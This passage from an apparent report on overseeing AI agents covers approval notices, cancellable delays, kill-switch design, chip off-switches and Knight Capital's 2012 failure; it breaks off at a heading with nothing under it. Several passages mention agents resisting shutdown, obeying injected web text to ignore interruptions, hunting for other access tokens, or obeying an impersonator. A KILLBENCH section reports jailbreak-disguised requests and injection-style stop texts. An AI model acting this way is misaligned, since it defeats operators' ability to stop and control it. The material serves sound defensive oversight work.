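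A better display may not solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. Their final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

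The final study had 12 people, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Speed is still useful for a cancellable delay because it means more cancellations happen before the window closes. The increase in misplaced confidence is a reason to test a new notice before relying on it.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at people who have used an agent for months, whereas laboratory participants use one for about an hour. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, users also interrupt the agent more often, from about 5% to about 9% of turns (stretches of work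 by the agent).

Anthropic thinks users change strategy as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the shift may be people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

This reading is plausible, but the figures do not show that supervision improves. A new user can refuse an action at the approval prompt, whereas a user who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt. Suppose people always interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with approvals and 21% in sessions without, and all sessions have the same number of turns. If the share of sessions without approvals rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% solely because of the change in setting.

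An interruption in every fifth turn seems high, so the setting may explain only part of the increase. Longer turns could explain more of it. If experienced users gave the agent work that ran 1.8 times as long and interrupted at the same rate per minute, their interruptions would also rise from 5% of turns to about 9%.

A better measure would be the share of harmful actions that users stop before they take effect, which cannot be calculated from counts of interruptions. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who knew the programming language better were better at fixing silent defects, but people with more experience of AI agents were not. The sample was small, but the result does not support the idea that using agents a lot makes someone good at catching the agents' mistakes.

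A person can't interrupt a quick, irreversible action in time, so when a company's staff turn off routine approvals, that setting should not also turn off the delay on outgoing emails and payments.

### What the notice has to say

A reviewer needs to know what the agent is about to do, what or whom it will act on, what the result will be, and the deadline for objecting. Many approval prompts leave out the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but allows the agent to run whatever the script contains.

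The table compares two notices for an invented case in which an agent is about to email far too many people.

| Part | Weak notice | Better notice |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Run `remind.py` | Email a payment reminder |
| Target | Customer list | 214 customers. You asked: "Remind Harlow about the March invoice" |
| Effect | None given | All 214 receive it immediately, and you cannot take it back |
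| Time left | "Sending soon" | Sends at 14:32:10 unless you cancel (22 seconds left) |

The executor can count the recipients in its stored copy of the action, but it cannot reliably determine what the user meant. The notice therefore shows the count next to the user's own words and lets the reader compare them. This layout is meant to counter the pilots' tendency not to notice when automation does more than they expect. If the agent has bundled several effects into one action, the notice should first list those that the request does not mention.

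The last line also shows what happens if the person does nothing, because "22 seconds left" alone could mean either that the email will be sent or that the proposal will lapse.

The notice should not include the agent's opinion that the action is safe. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own earlier judgment did. For this reason, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests permission rules experimentally with prompts that describe the action without recommending approval.

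The notice also has to be short enough to read before the window closes. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites measurements of coding agents that write 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), while an average adult reads about 5.3. In a 22-second window, a person who spends 10 seconds noticing, deciding and clicking has 12 seconds left to read about 64 tokens, or 48 words. That is enough time for the better notice but not for a page of the agent's reasoning.

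### Where it appears, and how often

The notice has to reach people who are doing something else. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers rarely watched their agents in real time, perhaps because the agents' tasks were small and finished quickly. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the twelve participants wanted to do other work while the agent ran. A list of pending actions on a dashboard is useful for reference but poor at getting attention. If the window for cancelling is short, the notice needs to appear over whatever the person is working on, with a sound if the action is serious.

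The notice should include all the facts a person needs to make the decision. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page containing evidence of an error still missed the evidence, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Others never open the right page because they don't suspect that they need it.

Each notice should go to one named person. If it goes to a whole team, each member may leave the button to somebody else.

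How many notices a person can handle depends on how long each one takes and how many turn out to matter. Someone who handles 40 a day and finds one error a week reads about 200 notices for each error. The designer can reduce the load by grouping similar actions, such as 30 standard reminders, into a single notice. But grouping can hide a reminder with the wrong amount, so the notice should list separately any item that differs from the rest.

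### Making it easy to cancel

Cancelling should take a single click, with no password, no request for a reason and no "Are you sure?", because every extra step uses up some of the time left to cancel. A mistaken click does little harm as long as the executor keeps the stored copy and can announce the action again. Burglar alarms require a code to cancel because a burglar would otherwise cancel the call to the police, but an office reviewer has already logged in, so a second check adds little.

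People also need an option between cancelling one action and stopping everything. The controllers disagreed about how many aircraft to take over and how much authority to take from each, and they had no option that caused little disruption. A notice could offer both "Cancel this email" and "Hold all emails from this agent". A reviewer could use the second button when they suspect a wider problem but can't yet prove it.

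People will avoid pressing even an easy cancel button if it gets them into trouble. Suppose a wrong action costs $200 and a mistaken cancellation costs $5. If *q* is the chance that the action is wrong, cancelling is worthwhile when 200*q* exceeds 5(1 − *q*), which happens when *q* is above about 2.4%. If the reviewer also expects a reprimand for each mistaken cancellation, and dislikes it as much as losing $100, they will wait until *q* reaches about 34%. The reviewer will then let through actions that should have been cancelled, and the company will bear the cost of the errors.

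A successful early intervention often looks unnecessary, so counting "unnecessary" cancellations can mislead managers. Dekker and Woods describe a cycle in which controllers start to intervene early after a close call. Because they stop problems from developing, they never learn whether the interventions were justified, and they drift back to waiting. Companies that use agents can break this cycle because a cancelled email still exists. A colleague can later examine a sample of cancelled actions and work out what each would have done. Companies should use the results to improve the notice and the agent, and should not penalize reviewers for cancelling in good faith.

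### Testing with planted errors

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before any visible failure. Planted errors can reveal the overload earlier, but a high catch rate proves little if the company plants only a few.

Even if reviewers catch all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be about 5%. Reviewers with a 5% chance of missing each error would catch all 60 about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60), so at 95% confidence the test rules out only miss rates above about 5%. When reviewers catch every planted error, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted errors.

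| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If reviewers miss 3 of the 60, the best estimate of the miss rate is 5%, but a rate of up to about 12% remains plausible.

These limits apply only to errors like the planted ones. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. A test with only obvious mistakes will produce a low miss rate that doesn't apply to subtle ones. The company should plant several kinds of error, including actions that do more than the user asked, and report each kind separately. Splitting the errors this way makes the estimate for each kind less certain. With 15 errors of each of four kinds, a miss rate of up to 18% remains plausible for each kind even if every error is caught.

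Planting errors can also distort the test by making reviewers more alert than usual. If the agent makes one mistake a week, planting one error each working day gives reviewers six errors a week to find. Planting fewer would be more realistic, but at one a week, a test with 60 planted errors takes more than a year. As a compromise, a company can plant errors often before it relies on the delay and rarely afterwards.

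The test must also count how many correct actions reviewers cancel, because someone who cancels everything will catch all 60 errors. Reviewers should know that tests take place and see which errors they missed. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that gain may have come from practice. Participants' confidence stayed as high as before.

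The company can then use the executor's log to find the step at which each miss occurred. Suppose reviewers cancel 35 of 60 planted errors in time. Of the other 25, they never open the notice for 6, open it but do not cancel for 15, and press Cancel too late for 4. A longer window could help with at most 10 of these misses, the 6 unopened notices and the 4 late cancellations. In the other 15, the reviewer opened the notice and let the action go ahead, so the company should change what the notice shows or put those actions behind an approval gate.

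## Building a kill switch

Even careful reviewers miss some mistakes, and other mistakes take effect through actions that nobody thought to delay. Someone then has to stop the agent itself. Engineers of industrial machines have worked on this problem for much longer than software designers, who often leave undecided what happens when someone presses the stop button and what has to happen before the system runs again. Industrial standards specify both.

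### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric, which sells emergency-stop controls, distinguishes them by what happens to the power to the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). The last column below adds a software analogy for each category, which is not part of the standard.

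| Category | On a machine | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End the agent's process and cut its connections immediately |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Refuse new actions, finish or reverse the current step, then withdraw the agent's access |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its access in place |

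A category 0 stop is uncontrolled. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of the robot brakes as fast as it can, so the robot may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the robot stays on its path and loses power only once it stands still. Someone standing just beside the path could therefore be safer with a category 1 stop, even though it is slower.

A category 2 stop is a pause that leaves the machine powered. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, designers may use categories 0 and 1 to stop a machine in the event of danger, but category 2 only when changing its operating mode. This is probably because a machine that still has power can move again if its controls fail. Similarly, a paused agent that still has its passwords could be restarted by a stray message or a fault in the pausing program. Pausing is useful for redirecting an agent, but a kill switch should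 end by withdrawing the agent's access.

### What ISO 13850 requires

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known by its number, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop as a whole. Its main requirements are:

- A single human action starts the stop.
- The stop is available at all times and overrides every other function, but it must not disable other protection, such as fire suppression.
- It ends the dangerous movement without creating new hazards and without anyone having to do more.
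- It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command works in the meantime. The reset must not itself start the machine.
- It adds to guards and other safeguards and never replaces them.

ISO also requires that people be able to decide whether to press the button without considering the effects of the stop. The designer has to consider those effects beforehand, because someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller has no time to think about the production line. Many ways of stopping an AI system fail this requirement because they also cut off customers or ruin a day's work.

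Each emergency-stop button has a "span of control", the predetermined section of the machinery that it stops. A "Stop agent" button needs a clearly defined span too, so its label or manual should specify whether it also stops the programs the agent has started, the actions waiting in the executor, and other agents doing the same job.

The standard exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Similarly, if an agent's only dangerous act is a single instant transfer of money, delaying the transfer protects the company better than any kill switch.

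### A safe state for a half-finished task

The aim of an emergency stop, according to a European Commission guide, is to stop hazardous functions "as quickly as possible, without creating any further risks". These two requirements can conflict. ISO notes that some equipment, such as a magnetic chuck, may have to keep running after the stop. The chuck holds a workpiece by magnetism and would release it if it lost power.

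Stopping a software agent partway through a task can cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, and somebody stops it after 60,000. If the agent has been deleting each record from the old database after copying it, neither database is complete, and the company's other programs will fail for many customers whichever one they use. If the agent has only been copying, the old database still works and an administrator can discard the copies.

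In the second design, the safe state is that the old database is complete and in use, and the agent can reach it from any record by stopping. The only delicate step is the switch-over, when the other programs start using the new database. The executor should perform it as a single step that happens completely or not at all. A stop command that arrives during this step takes effect when the step ends.

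The order of steps also matters for payments. If an agent handles a cancelled order by refunding the customer and then recalling the parcel, a stop between the two steps leaves the customer with both the money and the goods. If the agent recalls the parcel first, a stop leaves the customer with neither, which is annoying but easy for the company to fix. If a stop leaves it unclear whether a payment went through, the safe state is to make no further attempt until someone has checked with the bank.

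A controlled stop also needs a time limit, or an agent stuck in one step would never stop. Suppose the executor allows 20 seconds to finish or reverse the current step before it cuts everything off. That is reasonable for a database migration, but an agent sending 50 customer records a second to a stranger would disclose another 1,000 in that time. The designer can combine the two categories by cutting outside connections immediately and allowing internal work the 20 seconds.

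Some systems cannot be stopped without harm because people depend on them. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the law of interrupting AI agents, argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should be able to keep providing a minimum service during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. If an agent assigns ambulances, its safe state has to include dispatchers who can do the work without it and have practised before anyone uses the kill switch.

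### Eight places to stop an AI system

Machines usually have an obvious power supply to cut, but an AI agent may use a model in one company's data centre, run its programs in another's and act on accounts at a third. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the possible interventions into levels, from hardware up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control over the switch but may have neither developed nor bought the AI system.

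The table applies this approach to eight places, from narrow to broad. The times are rough estimates for a control prepared in advance.

| Place | Who controls it | How fast | What it misses | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | The program that passes it on | Under a second, if the request is still waiting | The agent's next request | Almost nothing |
| A session | The agent's operator | Seconds | Other sessions and scheduled jobs | The user's unfinished work |
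| An agent and its sub-agents | The agent's operator | Seconds to minutes | Sub-agents missing from the records | Work for others who share the agent |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds, or until they expire | Anything the agent can do without them | Other programs that use them, and sometimes the clean-up |
| Network access | Network administrators | Milliseconds to minutes | Work inside the boundary, and other routes out | Services on the same connection |
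| The model service | The developer or host of the model | Seconds to minutes | Programs already running, and copies of the model elsewhere | The work of every customer cut off |
| Chips | The cloud provider or data-centre operator | Seconds to minutes by hand | Chips elsewhere | Other jobs on the same chips |
| The data centre | Its operator | Minutes, because of backup power | Other data centres | Everything else it hosts |

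One product can cover several of these places. Axios describes a switch from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do parts of its work, are easy to miss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent in charge of others pass the shutdown signal on to them. That fails if the first agent has crashed, so the framework adds automatic time limits for orphaned sub-agents and caps on their number and activity. For example, if a company allows at most 20 sub-agents, each making six calls a minute for no more than ten minutes, a failed shutdown can result in at most 1,200 more calls,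 as long as orphans cannot start sub-agents of their own.

Revoking credentials avoids the need for a complete list of sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. However, some services accept a credential until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. An agent may also have found someone else's credentials, which the scheme would not revoke. The Claude Code agent, for example, went looking for other access tokens. The executor should keep its own credentials until it has finished or reversed the current step.

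Network controls can react faster than any person. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. Sentry monitors the agent from outside the computer it runs on, so taking over that computer does not give the agent control of the monitor. A boundary control does not stop harm inside the boundary, such as an agent deleting the company's own files.

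For a model service, the narrowest control available determines how much a shutdown disrupts beyond its target. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a global shutdown. A provider that wants to cut off one group of users needs a way to identify them in place before an emergency.

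Cutting off computing power is the bluntest approach. Cloud companies can already suspend an account or limit its chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. But the customer may move to a provider in another jurisdiction, and this method doesn't work on chips that customers run on their own premises. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that unplugging a whole data centre requires disconnecting its backup supply too, and harms any important non-AI computing there. Unplugging only particular servers leaves the others running.

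In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial" but that stopping an AI system worldwide would be almost impossible. Every place in the table has this limitation, because its owner can stop only what runs there. The network and chip levels also show that a control's breadth depends as much on how an operator uses it as on where it is. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an operator can block one internet address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole building.

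They advise looking for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, which means finding out where it comes from, who owns the right control and how to reach them. This takes time and thought, but ISO wants people to be able to press the button without stopping to think. A company can reconcile the two by deciding the order of escalation in advance. The first button stops one agent and its sub-agents and leaves their work in a safe state, so anyone entitled to use it can press it on suspicion. If outgoing traffic has not stopped within 30 seconds, the network team cuts the connection, and if that fails, the model's provider blocks the account. Broader stops still require thought, but unless the first stop has failed, the agent is no longer running freely while people decide.

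### Why the stop cannot be a message to the agent

Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window is quick and often works, but it makes a poor kill switch because the agent has to receive the message and obey it. Many agents read new messages only between steps, so a long-running command continues. A sub-agent may never receive the message. The agent may also be following text from a web page that tells it to ignore interruptions, or it may resist the shutdown. The operating system can end the agent's process without the agent noticing or agreeing.

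Sometimes a defender can only send an agent a message. For example, a website owner cannot switch off a stranger's agent that is harvesting personal data from the site, but can put text on its pages for the agent to read. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether such text can halt an agent in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data or probing a site for security weaknesses, which they disguised with ten known methods of getting around a model's refusals. The agents worked on copies of websites in a closed test environment, and the stop text always appeared on the second page they visited.

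They tried four kinds of text. The first was a plain command to stop, written in the style of a prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model follow instructions from a page instead of its user. The second was a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws. The third was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to make a different model refuse. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for text that leads a model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

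The first column of figures below shows how often agents halted immediately, averaged over 13 combinations of model and agent type. It excludes trials in which the agent refused before it saw the text. The second column shows how many harmless tasks an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed with the same text on the page.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
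| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Injected command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard did best against agents that used Grok-4.3 and could see images of the page, halting 98% of them. Averaged over all four texts, the halt rate was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4. When the attacker had told the agent beforehand to ignore stop signals, AutoGuard's average fell to 16.4% and the injected command's to 7.7%. The legal notice halted only 0.16% of agents whose model had lost its safety training.

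These rates are also optimistic because KILLBENCH made sure that every agent that got far enough received the text. On a real site, an agent might skip the page or never process the part that contains the notice. Lee, Kim and Park ran each combination only once, and they measured whether the agent stopped, not whether it had been about to succeed. Developers are also trying to make agents ignore instructions hidden in web pages, and if they succeed, the injected command will become less effective.

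A website owner may care more about the harm to legitimate agents than about the missed attacks. Lee, Kim and Park suggest placing the text only where the danger is concentrated, such as payment pages and bulk downloads. A company stopping its own agent can avoid both problems because it controls the agent's process, credentials and connection.

### A button or a heartbeat

A button sends a command, so it fails if the connection carrying it is broken. With a heartbeat switch, also known as a dead man's switch, the system needs a permission that somebody keeps renewing, and it stops when a renewal doesn't arrive. Some locomotives have a similar control that stops the train if the driver lets go.

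The disadvantage is that a broken connection now stops the system when nobody wants it to. Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds and a server renews it every 20 seconds. One lost renewal does no harm, but an outage of more than a minute stops the agent. An operator stops the agent by ending the renewals, after which it may run for up to 60 more seconds. An agent that pays one wrong refund every two seconds would pay 30 in that time. If each permission lasted a day, short outages would rarely stop the agent, but it could pay up to 43,200 more wrong refunds after the operator ended the renewals.

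Using both controls avoids most of this trade-off. The button stops the agent within a second or so when the connection works, and the heartbeat stops it within a minute when it doesn't. The program that enforces the heartbeat has to run outside the agent. One simple way is to issue credentials that expire after a minute unless a separate service renews them.

A designer also has to decide what a renewal means. If a server sends renewals automatically, they show only that the server is running. A person asked to confirm every minute would soon click without thinking. It is better for the server to renew the permission only while the monitoring programs are working and somebody has signed in as the person on duty.

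### Off-switches inside chips

Some researchers want to build the heartbeat into the chips that run AI models. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip should stop unless an authorised message arrives every minute. Petrie (2025) gives a detailed design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He chose a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, physically shielded and in an unknown location.

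The design puts thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, on each chip. Each one controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use of the chip.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
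3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The block needs only a public key to check the signature, so the chip contains no secret worth stealing. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

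An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. He aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so a laboratory that unlocked a few by hand would not defeat that purpose.

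The weak point moves from the chip to the authoriser. A thief with the signing key could unlock every chip, and someone who destroyed all copies of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together and keeping backups of the keys in different places.

He also suggests licences that last for days, so that chips can keep working through a network failure. Such a switch is too slow to stop an agent that is sending out wrong payments, but it suits problems such as stolen chips or a training project that a government has prohibited. The allowance also counts operations instead of hours, so a chip that is on but idle keeps what it has left.

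This design has not been built, and only new chips could include the blocks. Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), estimated that existing chips with common security features might support a version in firmware, the basic software built into a device, within a year. That version would be easier to attack. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* (2024) objects that such measures could make American chips more expensive and leave users worried that the US government could shut down their computing on its own. Petrie's circuits cannot remove that worry, because he leaves open who would issue the licences.

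### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A company can fully control its own servers and still fail to stop them. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator, shows how each stage of the response went wrong.

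Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one server, which still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. When trading opened, the missed server began sending small orders and kept sending them, because a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted how many shares it had already traded.

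Knight had a warning well before any damage. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The servers kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

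The 212 customer orders that triggered the fault led to 4 million trades, or almost 1,500 a second. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the servers ran. If it had grown at a constant rate, disconnecting the servers after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

Knight had no procedure for halting these servers when they behaved abnormally, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technicians therefore looked for the fault first. For a system that can lose millions of dollars a minute, the written rule should be to disconnect it before diagnosing the fault.

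Even with a good rule, someone would have had to notice the problem and decide to act. The SEC found that Knight lacked a control to compare the orders leaving its servers with those entering them, which could have revealed the fault almost immediately. The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Halting trading at $2 million might have stopped legitimate trading too often, but even a $100 million limit would have been reached within a minute.

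Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. It paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

### What remains after a stop

When Knight's servers stopped sending orders, the firm still owned billions of dollars' worth of stocks it had never meant to buy, and owed others it had sold without owning.

Tasks that an agent has started elsewhere may continue after the agent is stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a shutdown controller that uses records of what each agent has started. The controller cancels the agent's running and waiting tasks, disables its schedules and revokes its access. Agents must not be able to alter the records. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work because it cannot identify all of the faulty agent's tasks.

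Information that an agent has saved is harder to find than the processes it was running. The agent may have changed a configuration file, or written an instruction into a memory that other agents read. Those agents can continue its mistake long after it has stopped. Someone therefore has to search for what the agent wrote as well, and may have to stop other agents that have already used that information.

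Many servers also run a program that restarts anything that crashes. If an operator ends an agent's process, this program may treat the stop as a fault and start the agent again a few seconds later. ISO's rule prevents this by requiring that no start command work until somebody resets the stop. In software, the stop command should set a persistent "stopped" flag that the agent cannot change, and every program that can start the agent should check the flag first.

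The operator should then check from outside the system that the agent has stopped. A status page that reads "stopped" may show only that the command was sent. The operator can get better evidence by confirming that the agent's connections carry no traffic, the bank has received no new payment instructions, and the model service has received no new requests from the agent's account.

### Conditions for a restart

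On a machine, resetting the emergency stop and starting the machine are separate actions, so releasing the button doesn't start it. An agent needs the same separation. The reset should allow a restart only after someone has found the cause or removed the access that made the harm possible.

Before starting the agent, the operator should deal with whatever the stop left behind:

- For each half-finished change, somebody decides whether to complete it or reverse it.
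- A person reviews the actions that the executor has suspended, since they may come from the same error.
- An administrator replaces any credentials that the agent could have copied.
- Someone checks the agent's saved memory and restores an earlier version if it contains the faulty instruction.

After a stop, it is safer to restart the agent from a checkpoint that predates the problem, with fewer permissions and a lower limit on the number of actions. Resuming exactly where the agent stopped is more convenient, but it also brings back the plan that led to the stop. If the restarted agent behaves normally on work that the operator can reverse, the operator can restore the other permissions one at a time.

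### How often to test the switch

A kill switch can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it. Suppose such hidden failures happen at a constant rate of λ per year, and a complete test every τ years finds and repairs them. An emergency is equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average half the interval has passed since the last one. For small values, the chance that the switch fails when somebody needs it is:

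`P ≈ λ·τ / 2`

With a failure rate of 0.1 a year, or about one hidden failure in ten years, the results are:

| Complete test | Chance that the switch fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Every year | About 5% |
| Every three months | 1.2% |
| Every month | 0.4% |
| Every week | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that the test reveals every failure. Suppose a monthly test confirms that the button sends its signal but not that the sub-agents stop, and so finds only 80% of failures. If a complete test is run only every five years, the other 20% can go undetected for up to five years, and the overall chance of failure is about 5%, no better than with a complete test every year alone. Adding a complete test each year to the monthly partial ones reduces the chance of failure to about 1.3%.

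A second, independent switch helps a great deal. If each switch has a failure rate of 0.1 a year and the company tests both on the same day every year, the chance that both are broken when needed is about 0.33%. Testing them six months apart reduces this to about 0.21%, because the switches never reach the end of a test interval at the same time. These figures do not apply if the switches share a weakness, such as a login system that fails during the emergency.

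If the heartbeat connection breaks, the agent stops, so the operator can notice the failure. The heartbeat does not reveal a fault in the mechanism that stops the agent, so the operator has to test that mechanism by withholding a renewal and timing how long the agent continues to act.

Software does not fail at a constant rate. A switch that worked on Monday may stop working on Tuesday because a developer has moved the agent to a new server or given it a new way to send messages. Knight changed part of Power Peg in 2005 and did not test whether the function would still work if something activated it. A kill switch is also rarely used software in a system that keeps changing, so the company should test it on a schedule and after every change that could affect it.

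The test should use a realistic workload, with sub-agents running and actions waiting. It should check whether everything stopped and measure the stop latency. Any test data should be removed before normal operation resumes. In October 2011, Knight used artificial data for a weekend test of its disaster recovery. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices automatically, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

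## Deciding who may stop the system, and on what evidence

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Davis station, just outside Boston. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but none of the riders pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

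Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes this case in *The Law of Stop*. The decision to stop the escalator should have been easy, because the danger was visible, nobody needed training or permission to press the button, and pressing it would ordinarily have made people safer. The transit authority afterwards ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference, but telling people they may press the button takes little effort.

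### Four questions a working stop must answer

Perez argues that any arrangement for stopping a dangerous system must specify what can be halted, who may halt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The table simplifies his answers for four kinds of system.

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be halted? | The whole machine, at once | The process, in a fixed sequence | A train, with effects on those around it | Parts of the system, in several places |
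| Who may halt it? | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Drivers and controllers, with alarms from passengers | Developer, customer and cloud provider, each for its own part |
| What evidence is enough? | Seeing the danger | A reading beyond a set limit | Signals defined in a rule book | Mostly whatever the company decides |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Everyone's | Certified experts' and officials' | Passengers' and staff's | Unsettled |

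The previous section covered where an operator can halt an agent. The other three questions are about people, and older industries have had to answer them after accidents.

In many workplaces, the person who sees a danger has no authority to stop the machine. US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a chemical process to "qualified operators", while other employees have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California changed its rules for refineries so that any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one without asking a manager.

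Giving people the authority to stop a system does little good if they don't use it. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but research cited in *The Law of Stop* found that they do so in only about 3% of such cases, even though they are trained and have the controls in their hands. An office worker who has only been told that there is a "Stop agent" button will probably need more encouragement to use it.

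The right person can also receive the evidence and misread it. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, warned of high pressure during a leak of toxic gas. The operators blamed a common, long-standing problem with water in the pipes, and four workers died. When an alarm often has a harmless cause, operators need a rule for when to stop assuming that cause.

People who raise an alarm also need to hear that someone has received it. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but no one told them so. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track.

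A stop command also has to come from someone entitled to give it. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. A company that lets its agents accept stop commands by chat therefore also lets anyone who can imitate an employee stop them.

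### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

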